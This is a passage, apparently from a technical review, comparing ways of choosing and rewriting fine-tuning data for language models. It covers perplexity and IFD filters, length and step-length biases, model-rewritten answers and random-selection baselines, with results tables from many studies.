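IFD requires the scorer to process every example twice, which takes a lot of compute when it has billions of parameters. In *Superfiltering*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, instead used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose data for LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion. They also skipped the brief training before scoring. They estimate that GPT-2 filters the data about 20 times faster than LLaMA2-7B.

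The paper defines IFD as a ratio of perplexities instead of losses. The example above then scores exp(1.04 − 1.30), or 0.77, instead of 0.80. This change can alter the order of examples. A second answer might have a loss of 0.30 with its instruction and 0.40 without. It would score 0.75 on the loss ratio, below the first answer, but 0.90 on the perplexity ratio, above it. The perplexity ratio depends on the absolute drop in loss, so any answer whose loss is already low without the instruction ends up near 1. Two papers that both report "IFD" may therefore be selecting different data.

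GPT-2 can replace LLaMA2-7B only if the two models rank the examples in a similar order. Li and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They also counted how many examples were among those with the highest IFD under both models. In the table, Alpaca-GPT4 is the version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4.

| Dataset | Rank correlation, perplexity | Rank correlation, IFD | Shared examples in top 5% | Shared examples in top 15% |
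|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.73 | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| Evol-Instruct-70k | 0.76 | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

The agreement is strong over a whole dataset, as Li and colleagues say, but much weaker among the top-ranked examples, which are the ones a filter keeps. Selecting 5% of Alpaca with GPT-2 and with LLaMA2-7B gives two sets of about 2,600 examples that share only about 730. That is far more than the roughly 130 expected by chance, but changing the scorer still replaces nearly three-quarters of the selection.

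Models tuned on GPT-2's top 5%, 10% or 15% still beat models tuned on the full pool in every comparison the paper reports, with GPT-4 judging. If two mostly different selections both do well, the exact examples can't matter very much. Perhaps IFD helps by steering selection towards a broad type of example, and any scorer that roughly identifies that type will do.

The choice of scorer may matter more for other scores and subjects. Su and colleagues found that with their method, InstructDiff, two Qwen models shared over 60% of their selections, but a Qwen and a LLaMA model shared only 15% to 20%. When they tuned Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics, it scored about 26 with data selected using LLaMA models and 30.8 with data selected using a larger Qwen model.

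### Predictable datasets and larger gains

The largest study of perplexity in SFT points the other way from IFD. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, took 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese. They tuned them on ten English datasets:

- Alpaca, LIMA and UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, for general instructions
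- CodeAlpaca and Magicoder for programming
- OpenMathInstruct and MathInstruct for mathematics
- three parts of FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, covering knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension

In most runs, Harada and colleagues trained a model for ten passes over 1,000 random examples from one dataset. They tuned each base model both by updating all its weights and with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. Including further runs on mixed datasets and on 20,000 examples, they planned 1,070 models and successfully trained 1,059. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks and reported results mainly for ten of the base models.

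Across many of the tasks and models, datasets with lower perplexity for the base model produced larger gains. The average length of a dataset's examples correlated only modestly with the gains. The measured similarity in meaning between the training data and the test was an even weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.112 that was not statistically significant. This is surprising, because the mathematics datasets helped most with mathematics, and Magicoder helped with code.

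Alpaca and UltraChat improved models fairly consistently. The carefully curated LIMA dataset did not match them, even though every dataset supplied about the same number of examples and went through the same procedure. The FLAN datasets made models worse at most tasks. More data did not reliably help, since models tuned on 20,000 examples were no more accurate overall than those tuned on 1,000.

Only two of the 12 benchmarks use an LLM judge, so a judge's bias toward predictable text can't account for much of the perplexity result. But the evidence is weaker than the number of trained models suggests, because Harada and colleagues compared only ten datasets, three of them from one collection. Low perplexity also correlates with other properties of a dataset, such as having model-written answers, which tend to be more predictable to another model than human ones.

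The finding is also about whole datasets, so it doesn't tell a developer which examples to keep within one. A mathematics dataset with worked solutions may have lower perplexity than one with bare answers and also train a better model. But its most predictable solutions may belong to the easiest problems, and training on those alone could be worse than training on a random sample. Testing this requires an experiment that fixes the pool of examples and varies only the perplexity range that the filter keeps.

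### How length distorts the score

An answer's length affects its perplexity, even though perplexity is an average over tokens, because the first few tokens are usually the hardest to predict. Later tokens tend to be easier because the earlier words narrow down what can come next.

Suppose the first token of every answer has a loss of 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, and every later token has a loss of 0.5. A five-token answer then has an average loss of 1.32 and a perplexity of 3.7, while a 100-token answer has an average loss of 0.54 and a perplexity of 1.7. The short answer looks much harder, even though both are equally predictable after the first token. A filter that keeps low-perplexity answers will therefore tend to keep longer ones, and a filter that keeps high-perplexity answers will tend to keep very short ones.

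Adding up the loss instead of averaging it reverses the bias. The five-token answer has a total loss of 6.6, and the 100-token answer 54.1. Xia and colleagues tested this kind of score, which they call cross-entropy, on million-example pools and kept the examples with the highest totals. They point out that the rule favours long answers and ignores the length of the instruction, so it selects simple requests with extensive replies. It is therefore partly equivalent to choosing the longest answers.

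IFD showed a different bias. It favored short instructions, and those it selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the inflated perplexity of short texts, but this explanation is incomplete. A short answer has a high loss both with and without the instruction, so taking the ratio of the two losses partly cancels the effect. A more direct cause may be that a short instruction contains little information about the answer.

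Neither score did well on OpenHermes. With Qwen2-7B and a budget of 10,000 examples, IFD averaged 55.1 and total cross-entropy 54.0, while the worst of five random samples averaged 57.0. On WildChat, cross-entropy reached 60.4 with the same model, above all five random samples. It was the worst rule on OpenHermes but close to the best on WildChat, so its performance depends on some difference between the pools, and length is an obvious candidate.

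Length may also have affected the comparison by Harada and colleagues. The examples in FLAN's knowledge set average 22 words, including the question, compared with nearly 400 in LIMA and UltraChat. If the shortest FLAN answers have high perplexity because they are short, part of the correlation between perplexity and gains arises because very short answers make poor training data. A weak correlation with length does not rule this out, since the harm could come only from the shortest answers.

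### Step length in reasoning data

Several recent methods keep the reasoning traces that are most predictable to the model, on the theory that these suit it best. They usually rank traces by average log-probability, which gives the same order as ranking by lowest perplexity. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, showed that this ranking depends heavily on how the traces are divided into steps.

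Wang and colleagues collected 16,000 traces for 800 mathematics problems, five per problem from each of four reasoning models. Nearly all reached the correct answer. They scored the traces with Qwen3-4B-Base and kept the five most predictable ones for each problem. The selected traces had clearly longer steps than the rest.

The cause is the same as for short answers, but it recurs at every step. The first token of a step is hard to predict because it often sets the direction of the reasoning ("But", "Wait"). In one eight-token step, the first token has a log-probability of −6.69 and the average is −2.15. A 67-token step in the same data also starts with an unlikely token, at −5.48, but its average is −0.41. A trace with long steps has fewer of these first tokens relative to its length, so it looks more predictable.

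The selected traces had long steps but were shorter overall, averaging about 9,800 tokens against 15,400 for the rejected ones, so the filter was discarding the long traces that have done well elsewhere. It also drew heavily on one of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose traces have long steps and consistently scored much higher than the others.

Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. The simpler one leaves the first token of every step out of the average. The other uses linear regression to estimate how much the share of first tokens affects the score, and subtracts that effect. The table gives results, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Base after tuning on 4,000 traces.

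| How the traces were chosen | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Most predictable, no correction | 15.8 | 59.4 |
| Random, spread evenly over the four source models | 24.2 | 73.2 |
| Shortest | 20.8 | 71.2 |
| Longest | 26.7 | 77.8 |
| Most predictable, first tokens left out | 28.3 | 77.8 |
| Most predictable, regression correction | 30.8 | 80.0 |
| Least predictable, regression correction | 28.3 | 77.4 |

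Selecting data with the uncorrected filter gives a MATH500 score nearly 14 points lower than random selection does. On that test, most of the gain from the corrections only makes up this loss, and keeping the longest traces works as well as leaving out first tokens.

In the last row, after the regression correction, even the *least* predictable traces train a better model than a random sample does, and they come within three points of the most predictable ones on both tests. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the most predictable traces still give the best results, as they do with all four models the team tuned. But if familiarity were the main reason for the improvement, the least familiar traces should not beat a random sample. The correction may help for some other reason, such as a better mix of sources.

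### Which band works, by subject and budget

InstructDiff tests selection by perplexity within a single pool, which a comparison of whole datasets can't do. Su and colleagues selected the examples with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity from each of their four pools, at the same budgets as for their other methods. The table shows the average score in each subject.

| Subject | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Random | IFD | Superfiltering |
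|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Mathematics | 27.0 | 25.7 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 22.0 | 25.3 |
| Medical questions | 49.8 | 42.4 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 44.6 | 38.3 |
| Code | 40.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 37.1 | 39.4 |

In mathematics, the most predictable examples worked best, and training on the most predictable tenth of the pool matched the score from training on all of it. The highest-perplexity band did clearly worse than a random sample. On medical questions, both extremes beat random selection and the middle band did worst, which doesn't fit any of the arguments for the three rules. For code, the middle band did best, but the margin was negligible. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics and LLaMA3-8B for everything else, so the subject may not be the only reason mathematics differs from the rest.

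On general instructions, all three perplexity bands beat the random sample. The bands share no examples, so this is probably due more to a weak random sample than to perplexity. IFD and Superfiltering do better than all three bands, but only on this subject. It is also the only subject that an LLM judge scores, and the one that Li and colleagues designed their method for. In code, tuning on the examples with the highest IFD left the model worse than no tuning.

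Subjects differ more sharply when examples are scored by entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are at each position, regardless of which token comes next. In mathematics, the examples with the lowest entropy scored 29.8 and those with the highest scored 21.6. On medical questions the order reversed, with 37.7 for the lowest and 57.0 for the highest. A selection rule tuned on one of these subjects would substantially lower scores in the other.

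The best band also changes with the size of the budget, according to Zhang and Gross (2026), in *PPL-Factory*. They treat selection as a trade-off between picking useful examples and keeping the variety of the pool. Let *P(s)* be the distribution of losses *s* in the pool, *Q(s)* the distribution in the selected set, and *u(s)* the usefulness of an example with loss *s* at the given budget. They maximise

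$$\int u(s)\,Q(s)\,ds - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

where the second term is a penalty that grows as the selected set departs from the pool, and λ sets its weight. The solution is

$$Q^*(s) \propto P(s)\,\exp\big(u(s)/\lambda\big)$$

When λ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 everywhere and the selected set has the same mix of losses as the pool, as a random sample would, while a very small λ concentrates the selection on the most useful losses, as a strict ranking does. The formula doesn't specify *u(s)*, so experiments are needed to find out which losses are useful.

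Zhang and Gross ran those experiments on Wikipedia text, with ordinary language modelling instead of instructions. When they kept 60% to 90% of the text, the most predictable passages worked best. Discarding so little mainly removes the hardest text, which contains much of the noise. When they kept less than about 30%, it was best to sample at random between the 10th and 80th percentiles of loss.

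For mathematics problems, they also changed the score. They computed the loss separately on the reasoning and the final answer, put both on a common scale and gave the final answer half the weight. They then sampled at random from a band around the middle that was one and a half to two times as large as the budget. They tested this on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, using three LLaMA models that were already instruction-tuned and budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%.

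Their method beat a random sample in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by about 1.4 points on average. Keeping only a strict middle band of perplexity, with no random sampling, beat the random sample in only five. Keeping the examples with the highest perplexity beat it in six, five of them on MATH with the two smaller models. So hard examples can help on hard problems, though with the 8-billion-parameter model they lost to random selection every time.

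These margins are small. The paper reports two different GSM8K scores, 67.3 and 70.2, for the same method with the same model and a 10% budget, which gives some idea of the noise. This 2.9-point gap is larger than nearly all of the method's leads over random selection. The advantage looks more solid at a 1% budget (about 75 examples), where the method scored 62.9 and a random sample scored 58.1.

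Trimming the extremes seems to be the more dependable part of the middle-band idea. Before its main ranking, InstructDiff orders the examples by how much light tuning changes the model's loss on them, then discards the top and bottom tenths. Without this step, its score fell from 31.7 to 29.1 in mathematics and from 56.4 to 50.9 on medical questions.

In larger pools, the advantage of perplexity rules shrinks or disappears. Superfiltering scored nearly twice as much as random selection on 10,000 Alpaca examples, but when Su and colleagues selected a tenth of all 52,000, it scored 6.6 and random selection scored 7.2. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the middle band on a pool of two million examples that developers had used for a real 16-billion-parameter model. Averaged over five runs on four benchmarks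 with answer keys, the middle band scored 81.9 with 70,000 examples and 82.5 with 100,000, while random samples scored 82.6 at both sizes.

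## Having a model rewrite the answers

Selecting by length or perplexity leaves the answers unchanged, so the selected answers can only be as good as those already in the pool. The alternative is to keep the instructions and have a language model write new answers, either by revising the old ones or by starting from scratch. Either way, training on the new answers usually produces a better model than training on the old ones, though researchers disagree about why.

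### Criticise, then improve

Zhao and colleagues rewrote the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca and from Evol-Instruct. They gave GPT-3.5 each instruction with its answer, told it to be "precise but picky", and had it work in two steps:

1. It explains why the answer is not good, looking at helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure.
2. It uses this criticism to write a better answer with the same content. The prompt suggests adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points or using "comprehensive words".

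The prompt is worded as if every answer had something wrong with it. Its first four criteria are the same ones GPT-4 was later given to judge the tuned models head to head, so GPT-3.5 was more or less rewriting the answers to meet the judge's criteria. AlpacaEval uses its own prompt, so its results are more informative. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates (in %) and the average length of the tuned models' answers (in characters).

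| Base model and pool | Win rate, original answers | Win rate, rewritten answers | Length, original | Length, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.16 | 6.00 | 1,810 | 1,732 |
| Llama-2-7B, Evol-Instruct | 4.09 | 5.12 | 1,866 | 1,289 |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 4.80 | 8.44 | 1,104 | 1,646 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 7.13 | 11.74 | 937 | 1,170 |

With Llama-2-7B and Alpaca, the win rate nearly doubles while the answers get slightly shorter. Longer answers therefore can't explain that gain, though they may contribute to the other two gains on Alpaca. The score of 6.00 is also higher than the 4.96 of Llama-2-Chat-7B. Meta built that assistant from the same base model and tuned it on 27,000 examples and about three million preference comparisons.

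The gains on other tests are smaller. Rewriting raised MT-Bench scores by 0.8 points with Llama-2-13B and by only 0.2 with Llama-2-7B and Mistral. On benchmarks with answer keys, Llama-2-7B averaged 56.4 after tuning on the rewritten answers, about two points more than with the originals and slightly more than with LIMA.

Both training sets contain the same 1,000 instructions, so the gain must come from the answers. But the rewrite changes several things at once. GPT-3.5 is a better model than the text-davinci-003 that wrote Alpaca, so it may have added knowledge or corrected mistakes. Its wording may also be more familiar to the model being trained, and so easier to learn from. Or judges may give higher scores to bullet points and fuller wording. If knowledge or corrections are the cause, a stronger rewriter should give better results. If familiarity is the cause, a model should gain from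 rewrites in its own words. If format is the cause, most of the gain should disappear on tests without a judge.

### Model-written answers against human ones

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) reports the most thorough tests of familiarity. The tests used five datasets with full solutions or explanations written by people: GSM8K, the algebra problems from MATH, ECQA (multiple-choice commonsense questions), and two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new answers to the same questions. For ECQA, GPT-4 saw the correct option but not the human explanation.

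Ren and colleagues then tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-Chat on each version, using 1,000 examples for mathematics and common sense and fewer for programming. The table shows accuracy in percent, measured without a judge, when the test came from the same dataset as the training examples.

| Model and source of answers | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
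| Mistral, people | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 | 32.3 | 27.6 |
| Mistral, GPT-4 | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| Mistral, Claude | 58.6 | 27.7 | 71.4 | 37.2 | 37.0 |
| Llama, people | 36.4 | 12.6 | 63.1 | 14.6 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GPT-4 | 42.8 | 15.0 | 65.6 | 15.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama, Claude | 43.3 | 13.7 | 67.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 |

The model-written answers win 19 of the 20 comparisons and lose the other by about one problem. The gaps are large for Mistral and often tiny for Llama.

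The models learned hardly any mathematics from the human solutions. Before this training, Mistral scored 41.3 on GSM8K and 18.5 on algebra, and training on human solutions raised each score by about two points. Training on the human algebra solutions lowered its GSM8K score to 26.4, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it to 55.3. Both models were already assistants with their own habits for working through a problem. Some of the deficit may come from human answers disrupting those habits, and a base model has fewer such habits to disrupt.

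GPT-4's algebra solutions are also twice as long as the human ones, at 327 tokens against 162, so the extra detail could be why they work. To test this, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 write even more detailed answers, in one version step by step and in another by expanding the human solution into detailed steps. With Mistral, algebra accuracy fell from 30.2% to 23.9% and 22.3%, although these answers averaged more than 450 tokens. GPT-4's ordinary answers gave the best result in five of six comparisons across the two models. Past a certain point, then, more detail does not help. But every version was at least as detailed as GPT-4's ordinary answers, so the experiment can't show whether the initial doubling from 162 to 327 tokens mattered.

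### Familiar wording

Ren and colleagues measure familiarity by perplexity. For both target models (the models being trained), answers written by GPT-4, Claude and the other target model had much lower perplexity than human answers. This may be because language models are pretrained on overlapping text and end up writing alike.

To vary only the wording, the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then compared a low-perplexity version with a high-perplexity one. The low-perplexity version led to the higher score in all 12 comparisons. With GPT-4's answers, Mistral scored 60.0 on GSM8K and 30.3 on algebra using the low-perplexity version, compared with 54.7 and 23.1 using the high-perplexity one. On ECQA, most of the differences were two points or less.

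This is weaker evidence for familiarity than it looks, because the low-perplexity set seems to be just the original answers. Its scores match those for Claude's original answers exactly in all six cases, and those for GPT-4's to within half a point. The test therefore compares original answers with paraphrases, and a paraphrase chosen for its unusual wording may also be clumsier or contain new mistakes. Mistral scored higher after training on even the unfamiliar paraphrases than on the human solutions (54.7 against 43.4 on GSM8K), which suggests that wording explains only part of the advantage of model-written answers.

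*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) applies the familiarity idea to existing answers with a method called GRAPE. Many public datasets share instructions but have different answers. For each instruction, GRAPE computes the probability of every available answer under the base model and keeps the most probable one. This selection step requires no training and no new text.

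Zhang and colleagues tried it on 350,000 instructions from the training data for Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, another openly documented model. On the four benchmarks with answer keys, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.4 after tuning on the most probable answers, 43.2 on random ones and 42.1 on the least probable. (The paper's table labels the last group "Highest", apparently meaning highest perplexity.) The order was the same for Mistral and Qwen models.

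These results are much more consistent than those of perplexity filters, probably because GRAPE only chooses between answers to the same question and so can't favour easy questions.

A model should be most familiar with its own text, but Zhang and colleagues found that training on it worked worse than training on the original answers. They tuned a base model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Mistral-7B averaged 28.4 when trained on its own solutions and 32.7 when trained on the original answers, while Llama-3.1-8B averaged 29.4 and 36.8. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of variety in self-written solutions. Another possibility is that the solutions contained more mistakes.

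An answer can also have low perplexity without being in a style the target model would normally use. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) found this with deliberately repetitive answers, which the target model would rarely write. On ECQA, these answers had a perplexity of 4.9 under Mistral, compared with 5.6 for GPT-4o's ordinary answers. Each repetition is easy to predict from the text before it, which lowers the average even when the style is unfamiliar to the model.

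Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, compares ways of generating answers, such as different teacher models or prompts, on a small sample of about 50 questions:

1. The target model answers every question in the sample.
2. For each candidate answer, the prompt shows the target model its own answer to a *different* question, as an example of style to follow.
3. The target model's perplexity on the candidate is computed with this prompt. A candidate in another style now looks less predictable.
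4. The method averages these perplexities for each way of generating answers and picks the way with the lowest average.

Using a different question in the second step means that the example conveys a style without giving away the solution.

Over 16 tasks and three target models, this choice gave an average accuracy of 64.19%, compared with 62.97% averaged over all the ways of generating answers. Always using Claude's ordinary answers came within 0.66 points of the new method. The gain is modest partly because the choice hardly matters on many tasks. On tasks where more training data made a difference, the rank correlation between the score and the final results averaged about 0.42, so familiarity predicts which answers will work only moderately well. No single way of generating answers was best everywhere. Step-by-step answers, for example, had done worse in the 2024 experiments but beat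 Claude's ordinary answers on GSM8K with Mistral.

### Does the rewriter have to be stronger?

If rewriting works by passing on knowledge, the strongest model should write the best training answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on about 80,800 questions in mathematics, programming and logic. They collected answers from six models and filtered them for correctness. They then compared the answers GRAPE chose with those from the strongest of the six models, Llama-3.1-405B, and with a third set of three times as many answers, chosen at random. The table gives averages over nine scores on mathematics and programming tests.

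| Base model | Answers from the strongest model | Three times as many random answers | Most probable answers (GRAPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

The most probable answers give the best results with every base model. Their lead is by far the largest with Qwen, perhaps because the six models included a bigger Qwen with a similar style. The result shows that, among correct answers, how well the answers fit the model being trained matters more than the strength of the model that wrote them. It doesn't show that correctness is unimportant, since the filter had already removed most wrong answers.

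Ren and colleagues did without the stronger model in their 2024 study. They showed Mistral two of its own correct answers next to the human solutions to the same problems and asked it to rewrite the other human solutions in its own style. They discarded rewrites whose final answers failed an automatic check.

On GSM8K, Mistral scored 51.0 after training on its own rewrites, compared with 43.4 for the human solutions and 59.7 for GPT-4's answers. The rewrites thus produced nearly half the improvement over human solutions that GPT-4's answers did. On ECQA, they raised the score by only one point, from 68.0 to 69.0. In algebra, only 240 of the 1,000 rewrites passed the check. Training on those gave a score of 19.6, compared with 17.4 for the human solutions to the same problems.

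These rewrites helped, whereas Zhang and colleagues' self-written solutions did harm, probably because a rewrite starts from a human solution and can contain reasoning that the model would not have found alone. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral only on correct answers it had produced unaided, its ECQA score fell to 58.6. Many of those answers had reached the correct option by unsound reasoning, which a check of the final answer can't detect.

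In a last experiment, the target model answered first and GPT-4 corrected its mistakes, changing as little as possible. For Mistral, the corrected answers averaged 134 tokens and a perplexity of 2.47, against 165 tokens and 3.81 for answers written entirely by GPT-4. Training on the corrected answers worked about as well, scoring higher in algebra (31.4 against 30.2) but lower on GSM8K (56.2 against 59.7). A stronger model can apparently provide most of its benefit through corrections. The results also suggest that once answers are fairly familiar to the target model, making them more familiar helps little.

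### Format, consistency and judges

These experiments used tests with answer keys, so a judge's preferences can't explain their gains. But Zhao and colleagues' largest gains were on a benchmark scored by a judge, where format may matter much more.

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) presents ReAlign, a method that deliberately changes the format of answers. Its developers defined 46 kinds of task and wrote a preferred format for each. The format for a mathematics puzzle is a short analysis, numbered steps, an explanation, and then the result. A classifier identifies the task, and ChatGPT rewrites the answer to fit the format unless the request calls for a different one. For five kinds of task that depend on facts, ChatGPT also gets search results.

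On No Robots, a set of 10,000 examples written by people, ReAlign noticeably changed only 16% of the answers and left the average answer length at 212 tokens. A LLaMA-2-13B model tuned on the result still rose from 44.3% to 48.1% on AlpacaEval, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The rewriter and the judge come from the same model family, which may have raised the score. When GPT-4 and people compared models for readability, people called more ties than GPT-4 did. The ReAlign paper suggests that better structure may lead GPT-4 to judge surface format and overlook the content.

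Format can also improve results on benchmarks scored without a judge. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.8% to 56.6% when ReAlign rewrote the GSM8K training solutions. The rewrite lengthened the solutions from 131 tokens to 328, so the models also learned to write out more of their working. Further tests indicate that longer or step-by-step solutions help less without the organised format. On the harder MATH problems, though, the same model only improved from 5.0% to 5.5%. A better format can help a model use the mathematics it already knows, but evidently doesn't teach it more.

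*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) contains the experiment that best separates the three explanations. Three models of different strength (GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat) each produced one set of answers by rewriting human answers and another by answering from scratch. The instructions were 944 programming questions from Stack Exchange and 407 examples from LIMA.

Li and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B on the programming answers and tested it by running the code it wrote. They trained Llama-3-8B on the general answers and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. In the table, each correctness rating is the average GPT-4 gave to a sample of the training answers, and the other two columns are percentages.

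| Who wrote the training answers | Correctness, programming | Programming tasks solved | Correctness, general | Win rate, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.70 | 26.6 | 4.14 | 1.93 |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting | 3.70 | 29.8 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| GPT-3.5, from scratch | 3.45 | 31.0 | 4.16 | 5.67 |
| Llama-2-70B, rewriting | 3.54 | 29.8 | 4.11 | 3.96 |
| Llama-2-70B, from scratch | 2.71 | 30.9 | 4.22 | 6.25 |
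| Llama-2-13B, rewriting | 2.68 | 26.6 | 3.89 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-13B, from scratch | 1.70 | 26.4 | 3.48 | 6.22 |

Llama-2-13B, the weakest rewriter, more than tripled the win rate, from 1.93 to 6.22, although GPT-4 rated its answers less correct than the human ones. Its rewrites worked better than GPT-3.5's and as well as the 70-billion-parameter model's. It is an older model and probably contains little knowledge that Llama-3-8B lacks. Knowledge from a stronger model therefore can't explain the gain, and the length control makes length an unlikely cause.

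In programming, the same weak model's answers brought no gain, which suggests that familiar wording or a neat format isn't enough. But the answers didn't need to be perfect either. Llama-2-70B's answers were clearly less correct than the human ones, and training on them still produced a model that was better at programming.

So the best explanation depends on the test. On judge benchmarks, most of the gain seems to come from wording and format, which even a weak model can supply. On tests with answer keys, familiar wording helps as long as the answers are mostly right, and a stronger model helps mainly by making fewer mistakes. No experiment here cleanly separates the effect of familiar wording from that of a format judges score highly, because a model's own style includes both.

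Li and colleagues argue instead that model-written answers work because they are consistent. When asked about sorting, GPT-3.5 regularly suggests the same few standard algorithms, while people's suggestions range from conventional to eccentric. In the LIMA examples, perplexity varied more than twice as much among human answers as among those GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch, even though LIMA's creators had aimed for a consistent style. But the answers GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch were also more predictable on average, so the effects of consistency and familiarity are hard to separate.

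SCAR selects data based on this idea. It trains a small ranker to put answers that a model wrote from scratch above model rewrites, and rewrites above human answers, as long as both answers in a pair are good enough. It then keeps the top-ranked examples from a new pool. OLMo-7B tuned on 5,000 examples that SCAR chose from the 320,000 in the Tulu 2 mixture reached a length-controlled win rate of 5.64, compared with 3.86 when tuned on all of them. SCAR's advantage over other selection methods shrinks to between one and three points when a single model wrote the whole pool. On a mixed pool of model-written general answers, keeping the longest did about as well as SCAR.

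### What newer models do to a text

Most of these rewriters date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models also pull text towards a common style. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories of about 244 words each, taken from sources such as Reddit posts and oral histories. Average perplexity, measured with GPT-2, fell from 22.8 for the originals to 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude's and 21.8 for Gemini's.

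The rewrites were also more alike in style than the originals. All three models moved 13 measures of style in the same direction, with fewer contractions, fewer uses of "I" and "we", longer words and many more dashes. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone and succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% by guessing. Leaving the word "improve" out of the prompt made little difference, but asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third.

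GPT-5.4 changed the style least but lowered perplexity most. Predictability and uniformity are therefore partly separate, and an experiment could use rewriters like these to vary one more than the other. Van Nuenen did not train any models on the stories, so the study doesn't show which property makes better training data. A uniform voice may suit an assistant, but the same rewriting would remove much of what a model meant to write in many voices needs to learn.

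### Cost and errors

Rewriting needs at least one model call per example, which takes little compute for 1,000 examples but much more for a large pool. GRAPE avoids these calls when several answers already exist, and self-aligned perplexity at least avoids generating a full dataset with every candidate method before choosing one.

Errors are the more serious problem. Even when Mistral was given the correct solution, 76% of its algebra rewrites failed the check, and Llama-2-13B-Chat followed instructions too poorly for Ren and colleagues to use it as a rewriter. GPT-4 often failed to correct a wrong answer when told to change as little as possible. Starting from a human answer does prevent some errors. In Li and colleagues' programming data, Llama-2-13B's rewrites scored 2.68 for correctness, while its answers from scratch scored 1.70.

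ReAlign uses simple rules to catch failed rewrites. It keeps the original answer if the new one is less than half as long, or if only one of the two contains code. For exam problems, it rejects rewrites that lack the correct result. Rewriting can also do harm that checking each answer on its own would not find. ReAlign rewrites only the first turn of a conversation, and the tuned model's score on the second turn of MT-Bench fell in three of its six comparisons.

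Zhao and colleagues' prompt has no check of this kind. Rewriting helped less on Evol-Instruct than on Alpaca, and they suspect this is because GPT-3.5 struggled with the longest Evol-Instruct answers, some of which run to thousands of tokens. Rewritten answers to mathematics and code problems can be tested automatically, but for most open-ended requests the only practical check is to have another model judge the answer.

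## Random selection as the baseline

Even selecting by length or perplexity requires scoring every example in the pool. Random selection skips this step, so it takes almost no compute. It also preserves the pool's variety. If 5% of a pool is about cooking, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about 500 cooking examples, with a standard deviation of about 22. The 10,000 examples that score highest on some measure could contain none.

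A random subset is also the right control for any selection method. A model tuned on selected data differs from one tuned on the full pool both because it trained on fewer examples and because a method chose them. Comparing it with a model tuned on a random subset of the same size isolates the effect of the method's choices, which is why *OnceSelect* includes a random baseline. But Diddee and Ippolito point out that papers very commonly show only that selected data match or beat the full pool.

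Beating the full pool is a weak test, because using less data can help by itself. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that each chose 10,000 examples for tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of them, SelectIT, has a model rate each example from 1 to 5 and favours examples whose ratings are confident and stay the same when the prompt changes. On the version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, SelectIT's examples averaged 65.5 over six benchmarks, compared with 64.0 for the full pool and 66.8 for 10,000 random examples. The order was the same on the two other pools.

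### Six methods on two large pools

Xia and colleagues ran the best-known test of random selection, which they first posted in 2024 and published in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025. They chose six methods that don't need a stronger outside model to grade the data:

- IFD and total cross-entropy, both of which depend on the model's loss
- SelectIT
- LESS, which keeps examples whose gradients (the weight changes that training on them would cause) resemble those of sample questions from a target task
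- DiverseEvol, which repeatedly adds the examples least like those it has already chosen
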